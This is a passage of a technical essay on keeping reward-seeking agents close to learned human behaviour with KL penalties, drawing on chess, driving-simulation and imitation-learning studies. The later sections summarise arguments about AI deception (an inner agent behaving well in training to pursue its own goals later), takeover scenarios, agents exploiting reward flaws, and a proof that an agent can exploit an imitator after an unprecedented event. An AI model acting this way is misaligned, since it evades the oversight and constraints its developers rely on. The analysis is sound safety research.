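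Cross-entropy is a more sensitive measure because it depends on the program's whole probability distribution rather than only its most probable move. It is the average of ln(1/π) over the moves people played, where π is the probability the program gave to each. Jacob and colleagues found that search improved cross-entropy too, from 1.440 to 1.418 nats for Maia1900. They had to calculate it from a smoothed version of the program's visit shares, because the search sometimes never tried the move a person played, which would make the cross-entropy infinite.

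Cross-entropy equals KL(h‖π) plus a constant that depends only on human play, so it rises only slightly when a program occasionally plays moves that people never play. In the example, the brilliant moves raise cross-entropy by ln(1/0.98), or 0.02 nats, about as much as search lowered it. A program could improve on the clone's ordinary moves, play a brilliant move in one choice out of 50, and still have about the same cross-entropy as the clone. KL(π‖h) would reveal the difference, but estimating it requires the human probability of the moves the program chose, and human records provide very little evidence about such rare moves.

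Accuracy also doesn't measure patterns that extend over a whole game. Suppose that in every position people choose the most common move 54% of the time, independently of their earlier choices. A program that always plays the most common move has the highest possible accuracy, but a person would do so for 40 moves in a row only once in about 50 billion games. Such a program never makes an unusual mistake, so it can be stronger than the people it copies.

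None of these studies tested whether the agents' combinations of traits stayed human-like. A direct test in chess might measure how often fast play, accurate tactics and long-range planning occur together in an agent's games, and compare that with individual people's games.

The closest work so far compares whole games on simpler properties. In *Amadeus*, Hanna (2026) built models of eight leading chess players, including Magnus Carlsen, from their games against players outside the group. The models played each other, and Hanna compared their games with 1,609 real games between the same players. Giving the network a learned description of each player mainly made the game results more realistic. Re-ranking a general model's five most likely moves by each player's style made the choice of openings much more realistic but had little effect on game results. Combining the two methods improved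 both openings and game results, but Hanna designed the combination after seeing the initial findings.

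## Which traits does a driving agent keep when it is anchored to a little human data?

Anchoring a simulated driver to a policy cloned from half an hour of human driving makes it follow human routes more closely, keep a more human pace and cause fewer collisions. It still hurries more than people do, and it makes far fewer mistakes than the clone. Driving researchers measure many traits of the same agent, whereas the studies of games mostly measured playing strength and move prediction.

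A reward alone seldom produces human-like driving, because it covers only what the designer thought to include. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained agents by self-play without human data. The agents exploited a flaw in the reward at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs. A designer can add a reward term for each missing habit, but Cornelisse and colleagues point out that GIGAFLOW, an earlier system of this kind, needed nine individually tuned terms. They instead kept their reward minimal and relied on the anchor to human data for these habits.

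### The training method

The human data come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of traffic scenes that the self-driving car company Waymo recorded from its own vehicles. Each scene lasts nine seconds. Training has two stages:

1. **Cloning.** A network learns to predict the driver's actions in 67, 200, 1,200 or 12,000 scenes, which is about 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours or 30 hours of driving. It learns only from the Waymo car, which had an expert human driver, because the recorded paths of the surrounding cars are noisier.
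2. **Self-play.** Copies of a new agent control every car, cyclist and pedestrian for 20 billion steps of a tenth of a second, or about 63 years of experience. An agent earns 1 for reaching the place where the recorded road user ended up, loses 1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and otherwise gets nothing. The loss includes 0.075 times KL(τ‖π), the direction that penalises neglect of likely human actions.

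"Half an hour" somewhat understates the human contribution, because self-play also takes its roads, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recorded scenes. With a 30-minute anchor, the agent caused a collision in 14% of tests when it trained on 10 scenes, and in 0.7% when it trained on 50,000. But the agents without an anchor trained on the same scenes, so the scenes can't explain why the anchored agents differ from them.

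### The results for each trait

Cornelisse and colleagues tested each agent as the driver of the Waymo car in 10,000 new scenes, while all other road users repeated their recorded movements. The researchers counted a collision as the agent's fault if the other vehicle was in front and the agent was moving toward it. The collision and off-road rates below are for the 30-minute anchor.

| Trait | No anchor | With anchor |
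|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| All collisions | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Leaving the road | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| At-fault collisions that changed the car's speed by over 15 mph | 23.3% | 2.0% |
| Average episode length | 38 steps | 64 steps |
| Error along the route | 13.33 m | 5.56 m |
| Error across the route | 2.39 m | 1.27 m |
| Realism score | 0.680 | 0.725 |

The error along the route shows how far ahead of or behind the recorded driver the agent is, and the error across it shows how far the agent strays from the driver's path. Both fall by about half, but most of the remaining error is along the route. The reward helps explain this, because each step of delay makes a future reward worth 1% less. Arriving after 38 steps is worth 0.68, and arriving after 64 is worth 0.53. The anchored agent gives up only some reward to drive more slowly. Its destination is the driver's position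 at the end of the recording, usually after about 90 steps, so it probably still arrives early in most scenes.

The same difference between steering and speed appeared in the 2024 predecessor of this method, which Cornelisse and Vinitsky trained on only 200 scenes. Their anchored agent's steering error equalled the clone's. Its speed error was nearly two-thirds lower than an unanchored agent's, but still more than twice the clone's. Anchoring reduced the agent's average distance from the human path from 1.32 to 0.54, and lowered the rate at which it reached its goal by about one percentage point.

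Some of the traits that changed are social. In videos of the newer agents, Cornelisse and colleagues saw the anchored ones keep longer following distances, avoid cutting in and yield at intersections, but didn't measure how often this happened.

At-fault collisions fell to 1.4% with 10 minutes of data, 0.7% with 30 minutes, 0.6% with 3 hours and 0.8% with 30 hours. The last three are too close to rank. Total collisions fell much less, so the anchored agent was in more collisions that were not its fault (1.3%, compared with 0.6%). The test may partly explain this increase, because replayed cars can't brake for an agent that drives more slowly than the original driver did, and a slower agent spends longer in traffic.

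The agent left the road more often at all four amounts of data. It may have learned this from the anchor. In the 2024 study, replaying the human drivers' inferred actions took the car off the road more than 12% of the time, and the agents left the road more often as the penalty grew.

None of these agents is superhuman at avoiding collisions. An at-fault collision in 0.6% of nine-second scenes is one for every 25 minutes of traffic, far more than a person causes. The rates were higher in the 200 test scenes with the most crossing paths, where agents with at least 30 minutes of human data caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of runs, compared with 4.9% without an anchor. When rule-based cars that react to the agent replaced the recorded ones, the rates were 2.2% to 3.6% with an anchor and 3.8% without. The smaller advantage suggests that the anchor mainly helps the agent fit in with human traffic,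 rather than making it a safer driver around any kind of car.

### Does the realism score compare traits jointly?

The realism score mostly compares traits one at a time. It comes from a public contest that Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*. The original version uses nine measurements in three groups:

- **Movement:** speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration.
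- **Interaction:** distance to the nearest object, collisions, and time to collision with the vehicle ahead.
- **Road:** distance to the road edge, and leaving the road.

The program simulates each scene 32 times. For each road user, it builds a separate histogram of the simulated values for each measurement and finds how probable the recorded person's values are under that histogram. It then averages over the time steps and combines the nine results in a weighted average.

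An agent can therefore match every histogram and still combine the traits in a way no person does. Suppose a driver spends half of a scene at 15 metres per second, 30 metres from the nearest car, and the other half at 5 metres per second, 5 metres from the nearest car. An agent that drives fast when it is close to other cars and slowly when it is far from them can produce the same histograms of speed and distance. Time to collision would reveal some of this difference, because it depends on both the gap and the closing speed, but it applies only when one vehicle is following another.

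Montali and colleagues score nine measurements separately. They started from the joint probability of the whole recorded scene under the agent's behaviour, but a scene has too many dimensions for this, and contestants submit only simulated samples, not probabilities. Separate scores avoid both problems and show developers where an agent goes wrong.

An increase from 0.680 to 0.725 seems to close roughly a third of the gap between the unanchored agent and human driving, although the scenes and versions of the score differ between studies. Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, found that random behaviour scores 0.454 and an exact replay of human driving scores 0.820, on scenes chosen to contain no recorded collisions or departures from the road. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports 0.653 for SUMO, a simulator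 that follows hand-written rules.

Cornelisse also scored an imaginary "superhuman" driver that copies each recorded path but never collides or leaves the road. It got only 0.72, which would have placed it 35th of 36 on the contest's leaderboard. Collisions and leaving the road now make up half of the score, and movement a fifth. In a sample of 5,000 scenes, 4.2% of the recorded paths contained a collision and 16.3% left the road. Cornelisse attributes nearly all the collisions to labelling errors, since the recordings show ordinary driving. An agent can therefore lose points for not reproducing these errors.

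### Why is the agent so much better than its anchor?

The clones drive badly. This table shows how often the clone and the agent anchored to it reached the destination without a collision or leaving the road, in traffic that replayed human recordings:

| Human data | Clone alone | Anchored agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 24% | 94% |
| 30 minutes | 37% | 97% |
| 3 hours | 54% | 97% |
| 30 hours | 67% | 98% |

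An agent with no anchor also succeeded 97% of the time, so nearly all of this competence comes from the reward and practice. The anchor mainly changes how the agent drives. The pure imitator, a version of the traffic model SMART trained on the whole dataset of 52 days of driving, had the highest realism score in the comparison, 0.755, but caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes.

Cornelisse and colleagues write that they don't know exactly how self-play corrects the anchor's mistakes, or how much the result depends on the anchor's quality. The size of the penalty partly explains the corrections. Suppose the clone takes an action that causes a crash 5% of the time. In the single-decision objective described earlier, cutting this to 0.5% adds 0.07 nats of divergence, which is a penalty of 0.005 at λ = 0.075. The cut also reduces the expected loss from crashes by 0.045, which more than offsets the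 penalty.

The same arithmetic applies to any human limitation that lowers reward. For example, the agent receives the exact position and speed of up to 31 road users within 50 metres, in every direction, ten times a second. A person would miss some of them. The anchor predicts what a driver did in the same situation, so the penalty discourages the agent from using information that the driver missed, but only as weakly as it discourages the agent from avoiding crashes. A small penalty tends to produce an agent with human manners but without human lapses, which is itself an unusual combination.

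Using more than 30 minutes of data did not raise the realism score. Cornelisse and colleagues suggest that the quality of the anchor limits it. That is hard to reconcile with their results, because the clone trained on 30 hours chose the driver's exact action 53% of the time, compared with 36% for the clone trained on 30 minutes, and succeeded almost twice as often. The reward, or the fixed weight on the penalty, may be limiting the score instead.

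### SPACeR and a larger anchor

The earlier system SPACeR (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to this second explanation. It anchored small driving agents to an imitator with 3.2 million parameters, trained on about 500,000 scenes. The imitator receives the whole scene as input, while each agent receives only its surroundings. The agents trained for a billion steps, with a penalty on KL(π‖τ) and a reward of ln τ(a) for each action a they took.

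| Agent | Realism | Movement part |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play without an anchor | 0.710 | 0.327 |
| The 2024 method with a clone of the full dataset | 0.716 | 0.341 |
| SPACeR | 0.741 | 0.411 |
| Best pure imitator | 0.766 | 0.490 |

These scores are not directly comparable with those of Cornelisse and colleagues, who used a different simulator and test scenes. They also note that pedestrians and cyclists followed their recorded paths while SPACeR trained, which makes it harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the anchor. Chang and colleagues trained a separate version that controlled pedestrians and cyclists too. It scored 0.729 for realism on these road users, compared with 0.648 for self-play without an anchor.

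The quality of SPACeR's anchor made little difference. When Chang and colleagues replaced it with a model a tenth of the size, which scored 0.636 on its own, the agents still reached 0.732. They conclude that the anchor works as a loose guide rather than a target to copy.

Nearly all of the benefit came from the KL penalty. With a reward for reaching the goal, adding the likelihood reward changed realism from 0.70 to 0.69, while adding the KL penalty raised it to 0.73. The likelihood reward favours always taking the most common action. If people turn left 60% of the time and right 40%, an agent that copies them earns −0.67 on average, while one that always turns left earns −0.51. The KL penalty, KL(π‖τ), contains the same term but also has one that rewards varied choices, so it is lowest when the agent matches the 60–40 split.

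Removing the reward for reaching the goal, while keeping the penalties for collisions and leaving the road, raised realism slightly further, to 0.74. An agent without that reward has less reason to rush. *TerraZero* (2026), which presents a rival method without human demonstrations, objects that a penalty like the 2024 one keeps agents close to recorded driving and stops self-play from exploring beyond it. A designer who wants human-like agents would want that constraint, and in these experiments it was weak enough for the reward to override it on both pace and mistakes.

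## Can a model of many people outperform each of them?

A model that only imitates people, with no reward added, can outperform every person it learned from. Mistakes that differ from person to person can cancel out, and the model can draw on different people in different situations. Most of the anchors described so far could show both effects because they are pooled, meaning they learned from the mixed records of many people.

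### How averaging removes mistakes

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied when a model earns a higher average reward than the best of the people who produced its training data. In their basic setting, a randomly chosen person responds to each situation, and the model learns the resulting probabilities perfectly. The model's probability for each action is then the average of the people's probabilities. Expected reward is linear in these probabilities, so a model that samples from them has an expected reward equal to the average of the people's expected rewards, which can't exceed the best person's.

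Lowering the temperature can change this. Temperature controls how often a model picks anything other than its most likely action. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from the probabilities it learned, and near 0 it almost always takes the most likely action. Zhang and colleagues prove that if always taking the most likely action earns more than the best person does, then sampling at any low enough temperature does too.

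Suppose two chess players each find the right move 45% of the time and otherwise make one particular mistake, which is different for each player. A model of both gives the right move a probability of 45% and each mistake 27.5%. At low temperature the model always plays the right move, although each player is wrong more often than right. If both players made the same mistake, it would have a probability of 55%, and the model would make it every time. Low temperature works like a vote, so it removes individual mistakes but reinforces shared ones.

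To test this, the researchers trained three networks on Lichess games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. The training data included the moves and result of each game, but not the ratings or board positions. Each network then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, set to three different levels. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a level of around 1500, while the one trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. At a temperature of 1, no network clearly outperformed the players it was trained on.

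Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. For the network trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of its chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, and by over 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious mistake, and that different players make different mistakes.

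Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third network failed because its sources were too alike. A player rated 1000 may play much like one rated 1500 who makes random errors, but players rated 1500 and 2000 differ in more than how often they make errors. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, moves did become less varied as the rating limit rose. These positions were mainly in openings and endgames, because most middle-game positions are unique, and three datasets are too few to show that a lack of variety caused the failure. In a separate simulation with five artificial experts, low temperature also helped the model beat the best expert when the experts differed enough.

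### Why the strongest Maia falls short

Every version of the Maia chess network also plays above the level of the players it learned from, according to Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*. They compare playing against Maia 1100 to playing against a committee of players rated 1100, because the players' individual mistakes tend to average out.

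Jacob and colleagues agree about the weakest versions, but they say the strongest, Maia1900, plays worse than the people it copies. Their account is more convincing because they cite the programs' public Lichess ratings, while the announcement gives none. They also report that playing strength rises much less from one Maia to the next than it does between the groups of players they copy. In Go, programs that only imitate human play have not got past the middle of the expert range on online servers, even when they learned from top experts and masters.

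Averaging over many players can remove individual slips, but it can't make up for a network that doesn't calculate ahead. Strong players make fewer slips and calculate more, so a model trained to imitate them gains less from averaging and loses more by not looking ahead. This is why adding search to Maia helped.

Lowering the temperature also takes the model further from human behaviour than its ordinary moves suggest. The program in the earlier example, which always plays the most common move, diverges from human play by about 25 nats over 40 moves. A KL budget of a few nats for the whole game would rule this out. But if a developer applies the KL penalty only during training and then lowers the temperature for play, the penalty doesn't limit the divergence this adds.

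### Combining specialists

The proof that faithful sampling can't beat the best person assumes that everyone is equally likely to respond to every situation. In practice, lawyers write more about law and cryptographers write more about cryptography. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and shows that a model can then outperform each of its sources by matching each question to the right specialist.

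For example, suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of cryptography questions correctly, and a cryptographer does the reverse. Each writes 90% of their texts on their own subject and the rest on the other's. A model that samples faithfully from their combined writing answers a legal question like the lawyer 90% of the time and like the cryptographer 10% of the time, so it is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 84%, of the time. The same is true for cryptography questions. Each specialist averages only 60% over the two subjects. The model therefore has a combination of abilities that neither person has, even though its divergence from their pooled writing is zero.

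Abreu and colleagues tested this with artificial experts who wrote about a network of invented facts. In one experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts and believed falsehoods about the rest. A language model trained on their writing approached perfect accuracy when there were enough experts who wrote mostly about what they knew. Accuracy fell as they wrote more about subjects they didn't know. In another experiment, knowledge was spread at random, so the model had to rely on majority vote. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, its accuracy exceeded 80% at low temperature but stayed close to 20% at temperature 1.

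A harder test used questions that no single expert could answer. For example, one expert might know where a person was born and another who governs that place, but neither alone could say who governs the person's birthplace. The model answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. When it wrote out the intermediate fact first, it answered over 60% correctly. The result shows only that such combinations are possible, because the facts were simple and invented and the experts in this experiment made no errors.

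Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, distinguishes several standards for calling a model superhuman. A "strong" superhuman model beats the best single person over a whole set of questions, while a "super-strong" one beats whoever is best on each question. The model of the lawyer and the cryptographer meets the first standard (84% against 60%) but not the second, since the specialist on each question scores 90%. Separate limits on each trait fail in the same way, because a model can stay within all of them and still combine abilities that no one person has.

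Cunningham also describes ways imitation might meet the super-strong standard. A model that learns to predict astronomical records could find a cycle that no astronomer has noticed. It might use the cycle to complete a record of an observation, but still answer as an astronomer would if asked where Venus will be on a certain date. This case is hypothetical, and Cunningham had found no clear example. Specialisation can also make a model worse if the people who write most about a subject know least about it.

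### How an optimiser uses the pool

Now suppose a designer adds a reward and penalises divergence from the pooled anchor. The agent's simplest way to improve is to imitate the best person. In a pool of N people who contribute equally, the probability of any trajectory x is

τ(x) = (1/N) Σ h_i(x) ≥ h_i(x)/N

where h_i is the policy of person i. No trajectory is therefore more than N times as likely under one person's policy as it is under the pool, so

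KL(h_i‖τ) ≤ ln N

The divergence reaches ln N if no two people ever behave alike. Imitating the best of 100 people therefore requires a divergence of at most 4.6 nats per episode, and imitating the best of a million requires at most 13.8. The agent is then no better than a real person. But with another 4.6 nats, it can imitate only the best 1% of that person's episodes. It would then perform that well in every episode, which no person can do.

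The agent may do better still by switching between people during an episode. For example, 100 people might play a game with two phases, each person with a distinctive opening and middle game. Player 1 has the best opening and player 2 has the best middle game. An anchor without memory predicts each phase from the current position alone. If the positions do not reveal who is playing, it gives player 1's opening and player 2's middle game a probability of 1 in 100 each. The combination therefore has a probability of 1 in 10,000, although nobody plays that way.

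An anchor that conditions on the history of the game can recognise player 1's opening and predict player 1's middle game. Suppose that, after that opening, it gives player 2's middle game a probability of one in a million. The table shows the probability of each whole game and the divergence of an agent that always plays that game.

| Game | Players | Anchor without memory | Anchor with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
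| Player 1 in both phases | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 (9.2 nats) | about 1 in 100 (4.6 nats) |
| Player 1's opening, player 2's middle game | never | 1 in 10,000 (9.2 nats) | 1 in 100 million (18.4 nats) |

Without memory, the penalty is the same for a real player's game and for the combination, so the agent favours whichever earns more. If the combination earns 0.3 more than player 1's ordinary game and λ is 0.1, the agent plays the combination about 20 times as often as the ordinary game. With memory, the agent plays the combination about 50,000 times less often than the ordinary game, and a perfect anchor would rule it out.

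The anchor without memory becomes less informative about real people as the number of phases grows. With ten phases, there are 10^20 possible sequences of players, and this anchor assigns them all the same probability, even though only 100 of them have the same person in every phase.

A pooled anchor therefore limits combinations within an episode only if it conditions on enough history to identify who is acting, and if the divergence allowed over the whole episode is too small to allow a switch from one person's behaviour to another's. It doesn't limit combinations across separate episodes. If every conversation with a language model starts with an empty history, the model can answer one user like a lawyer and the next like a cryptographer without behaving unusually in either conversation.

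An anchor that remembers earlier answers in a conversation can do worse on later questions. Suppose the lawyer and the cryptographer each choose the subject of every text independently, so that they are equally likely to write a legal text followed by one on cryptography. If the legal answer was correct, the author is three times as likely to be the lawyer as the cryptographer. An anchor that accounts for this gets the cryptography question right only 45% of the time, compared with 84% without memory.

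### Anchors for one person or one skill level

A designer can avoid much of this problem by using an anchor that models one person. Even without memory, a model of player 1 gives player 2's middle game a low probability, because player 1 rarely plays it. The main difficulty is the amount of data needed. Maia Chess researchers describe one method that captures a player's personal style from 20 games and another that can recognise players by their moves. The second result suggests that a history of moves can contain enough information for an anchor to distinguish between people, although one game may not be enough.

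A policy anchored to one person can still have a superhuman combination of abilities. Zhang and colleagues prove that sampling at low temperature also improves on a single expert who usually acts correctly but sometimes acts at random. The resulting policy acts like that expert without the lapses, and there may be no human who is that consistent.

Anchors for one skill level are easier to train, since many people share a level. The current Maia can imitate players at any Lichess rating from 600 to 2600. But a rating combines many abilities into one number. One player rated 1900 may have excellent openings and poor endgames, and another the reverse, so a pool of such players still contains the abilities of a much stronger player.

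The requested rating can also take the model outside the human range. Zhang and colleagues mention the Decision Transformer, an earlier model that takes a target score as input. Users can request a higher score than any in the training data, and the model can sometimes outperform its best training example. A designer who wants human-level behaviour would have to restrict the ratings or scores that users can request.

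### Does imitation alone stay within human bounds?

Outperforming people at chess or general knowledge is different from endangering them. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced model trained only to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with that control would accept human extinction. A model that took control and accepted extinction would be a very poor imitation of anyone, and training pushes the model to be indistinguishable from people.

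Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments to the contrary. The one closest to the question of human limits comes from David Krueger, who suggested in 2019 that "achieve this goal optimally" may be simpler to describe than "achieve this goal as a person would". A learner that prefers simple explanations might then plan far better than the people it learned from. They reply that human records are full of evidence that people do not plan optimally, so a model that explained most of the data as human behaviour and a few cases as optimal behaviour would be more complicated. This reply is strong for a finished model that fits its data well, but weaker for a network partway through training, which might learn to plan before it learns how limited human planning is.

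Three of the other arguments involve a goal-directed process inside the model:

- **Directing attention.** Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that accurate prediction requires choosing what to compute, and that the part making these choices might seek resources in the outside world. Cohen and Hutter reply that its choices have only ever affected the computation in progress, so it has no reason to model any effects beyond that.
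- **Planning.** Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a model able to imitate human planning must itself be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept this, but point out that computing a plan doesn't carry it out.
- **Deception.** Evan Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that an internal agent might behave well during training in order to pursue its own goals later. Cohen and Hutter reply that training would probably replace such an agent with something simpler, because its goals don't improve the predictions. They say that this is not a knockdown argument, since it depends on how the network is built.

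Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that a predictor might give weight to the possibility that intelligent beings elsewhere produced its data and will insert a harmful "mistake" at a chosen moment. Cohen and Hutter consider this explanation of the data more complicated than one without such beings. Gwern Branwen imagined a model that comes to treat its output as a story about a superintelligence taking over the world, and continues the story. Cohen and Hutter answer that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so imitating one wouldn't give a model that knowledge.

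The answer to Branwen, like the main argument, compares the model with one person. But a pooled model can be easy to distinguish from any one person even when training has worked perfectly, as the example of the lawyer and the cryptographer shows. Abreu and colleagues' model also answered some questions that none of its sources could, by linking two facts. That is far from taking over the world, but the fact that no person knows how to take over the world is less reassuring when a model has learned from millions of people. The claim that almost nobody would accept extinction doesn't have this weakness, because pooling people who share an aversion doesn't remove it. However, that claim relies on a guess about how people would act with more power than anyone has had.

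Imitation may also leave a model below human level in some ways. The LessWrong post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* argues that people master a new field over weeks or months by changing their brains, and that a trained network can't reproduce this process because its weights are fixed. In the comments, the post's author proposes training a language model on text that contains no linear algebra, then giving it textbooks on the subject. Nobody had run this test at the time, but the author predicts that the model could not progress beyond the textbooks, because it would have to make sense of them afresh for every word it writes. One commenter replies that the model could write explanations for itself and build on them. Another points to a method from February 2026 that quickly converts documents into changes to a model's weights. If the prediction is right, a pure imitator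 could know more than any person and still be worse than most people at learning something new.

Cohen and Hutter's conclusion does not extend to agents that also pursue a reward. They think capable agents that plan over the long term are much riskier, and they want regulators to treat the two kinds of system differently. An agent trained for reward, with a KL penalty that keeps it close to an imitation, falls between the two. Cohen and colleagues argue that this penalty can fail even if the imitation would be safe on its own.

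## What can an agent exploit when the human policy is only a learned approximation?

An agent can exploit any behaviour that is more likely under the learned human policy than among people. Behaviour cloning leaves many small errors of this kind because they barely affect how well the policy predicts human actions. An agent that seeks reward will use whichever of these errors increase its reward.

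Training on human records gives a small KL(h‖τ), which is an average over what people do, but limiting the agent requires a small KL(π‖h), which is an average over what the agent does. Keeping KL(π‖τ) small as well does not guarantee this, because people and the agent can both be close to the anchor τ without being close to each other. KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that makes the direct distance between two towns on a map no longer than a detour through a third.

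Cohen and colleagues prove this with a biased coin. Suppose the human's coin (h) never lands heads, while the anchor's coin (τ) and the agent's coin (π) each land heads 0.5% of the time. Then KL(h‖τ) is only 0.005 nats and KL(π‖τ) is zero, but KL(π‖h) is infinite because the agent sometimes does something the human never does. Making heads rarer for both the anchor and the agent can make KL(h‖τ) arbitrarily small, while KL(π‖h) stays infinite.

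### Actions that people never take

If an anchor gives a probability of 0.1% to an action people never take, its cross-entropy on human records rises by ln(1/0.999), or 0.001 nats per decision. That is very hard to notice. For comparison, adding search to Maia1900 changed its cross-entropy by about 20 times as much. Yet an agent that takes the non-human action half the time diverges from the anchor by only 2.8 nats, and one that takes it every time diverges by 6.9 nats. With a perfect anchor, both divergences would be infinite.

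Under the driving methods' penalty, KL(τ‖π), taking the action half the time costs only 0.69 nats, even if the anchor is perfect.

More data reduces the error, but the agent's divergence from the anchor rises only with the logarithm of the amount of data. If an action never appears in N human decisions in similar situations, the data are consistent with people never taking it or taking it slightly less than once in N decisions. If the anchor gives the action a probability of about 1/N, an agent that always takes it diverges from the anchor by ln N nats. That is 6.9 nats for a thousand decisions and 13.8 for a million, so each tenfold increase in data adds 2.3 nats. Putting the action beyond a limit of 20 nats would take about 485 million decisions.

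The training loss also averages over situations, so a large error in a few of them can barely raise it. An anchor that gives non-human actions 10% probability in one situation out of 100, and none elsewhere, has the same loss of 0.001 nats. In that situation, an agent can act as no person would while diverging from the anchor by only 2.3 nats.

These errors affect a quantilizer less, because it limits the ratio of its probabilities to the anchor's. If KL(h‖τ) over a whole episode is D, the anchor gives a total probability of at most 1 − e^(−D) to episodes that no person would produce, and the quantilizer can multiply that by at most 1/q. With D = 0.001 and q = 0.1, at most 1% of the quantilizer's episodes are ones no person would produce. But errors accumulate over an episode. At 0.001 nats per decision, D reaches 0.4 after 400 decisions, so up to a third of the anchor's episodes may contain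 something no person would do, and a 0.1-quantilizer could choose such episodes every time.

A cruder protection is to remove unlikely actions altogether. Jacob and colleagues' Diplomacy agent did this in effect by considering only the 30 or so most likely actions. This method also removes rare actions that people do take, and an action with a probability of 0.1% may still be among those kept.

### Anchors that treat traits as independent

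Some errors don't shrink with more data, because the form of the model causes them. In the population described at the start, 10% of people are fast, 10% are accurate and nobody is both. An anchor that learns the two traits separately gets both rates exactly right, but it multiplies them and so assigns a 1% probability to a person being both.

| Behaviour in an episode | People (h) | Anchor with separate traits (τ) |
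|---|---|---|
| Fast and accurate | 0% | 1% |
| Fast only | 10% | 9% |
| Accurate only | 10% | 9% |
| Neither | 80% | 81% |

An agent that is fast and accurate in every episode has a divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from this anchor, but an infinite divergence from the true human policy. An agent that is both fast and accurate in a tenth of its episodes and neither in the rest has a divergence of only 0.33 nats from the anchor. Even without any reward, the anchor produces the impossible combination in one episode out of 100. Its training loss is just 0.011 nats above the minimum, and a designer who checks speed and accuracy one at a time will find no error.

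The anchor can also be stricter than real human behaviour. In the earlier example of ten correlated traits, about one person in 100,000 is in the top 1% on all ten, but an anchor that treats the traits as independent gives that combination a probability of 1 in 10^20. Such an anchor is too lenient where people have to trade one ability against another, as with speed and accuracy.

Several published models have this weakness in how they predict single actions. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes a policy cloned from videos of people playing Minecraft. The network first decided separately whether to press each key. In the paper's example, half of players move forward and attack, while the other half move left and drop an item. The best such a network can do is press each of the four keys with 50% probability. It then matches one of the two groups only one time in eight, and otherwise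 presses a combination that no player in the example uses.

A network that gives every combination of keys and mouse movements its own probability would need about 120 million outputs. The researchers reduced this by leaving out combinations with no effect, such as forward and back together, and by having the network choose the direction of mouse movement separately. The final network first chooses which keys to press and whether to move the mouse, from 8,641 combinations, and then chooses the direction from 121 options. The probability of pressing one key can therefore depend on the other keys, but the mouse direction doesn't depend on which keys the network has chosen.

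Both versions played about equally well, so a test of playing strength would have missed that the version with separate keys often pressed nothing. The researchers had removed every such moment from its training data, but sometimes no single key was likely enough for the network to press it.

The driving anchor in Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) gives a probability to each of 651 pairs of acceleration and steering, so it can learn any dependence between the two. The 2026 method from Cornelisse and colleagues divides forward movement, sideways movement and turning into 51, 51 and 127 steps, which makes 330,327 combinations. If the network gives each component a separate distribution, the anchor can combine the forward movement from one human manoeuvre with the turn from another. The simulator has a hand-written joint limit that keeps sideways movement within a fixed multiple of forward movement.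 This blocks some movements that a car can't make, but it isn't designed to block possible movements that human drivers don't make.

Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2023), in *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models*, compared several imitation methods in a simulated claw machine, where the player picks a point above a toy. A network that predicts the horizontal and vertical positions separately sometimes picks a point with no toy under it, because it combines the column of one toy with the row of another. A network trained to minimise squared error does worse, aiming between the toys. Grouping the recorded actions into clusters keeps each horizontal position paired with its vertical one, but the clusters are coarse.

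Diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine it step by step into a complete action, reproduced the human-like pattern best. They still picked a few points outside the toys. Adding steps that favour likelier actions fixed this but made the choices less varied. Diffusion models are harder to use as anchors, though, because a KL penalty needs the probability of an action, which they don't directly give.

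Predicting the components one at a time, each given the previous ones, also captures the dependence, as language models do with tokens. This works within an action or an answer, but traits such as speed and accuracy develop over many actions, so the anchor also needs enough memory to connect those actions.

### A new event and a simple plan

Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent could exploit even an ideal learner with an unlimited choice of models. This Bayesian learner gives every possible model of human behaviour a prior weight, raises the weights of the models that predict the human records well, and predicts with the weighted average of all the models. The models are all the computer programs that could produce such predictions, and each extra bit of length halves a program's prior weight, so simpler explanations start with more weight. No real computer could run this scheme, which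 is called Solomonoff induction after Ray Solomonoff, who proposed it in the 1960s.

The theorem is about unprecedented events, meaning events that have never occurred in the history the imitator has seen. Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x. When an unprecedented event E occurs, then for any reward v below the maximum there is a policy that earns more than v and whose divergence from the imitator, from then on, is at most

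Δ ln 2 nats, with Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d

U is the reward function, and ξ is the probability that the imitator assigned to the history so far. The program needs the product vξ to check whether its search has found a good enough policy. The constant d accounts for the search code.

The proof constructs programs that imitate people and then stop:

1. Take any program that predicts human actions.
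2. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until E happens, and from then on predicts the actions of a reward maximiser. It is at most Δ bits longer, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the first program's.
3. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions. No human record can therefore change the ratio of their weights.
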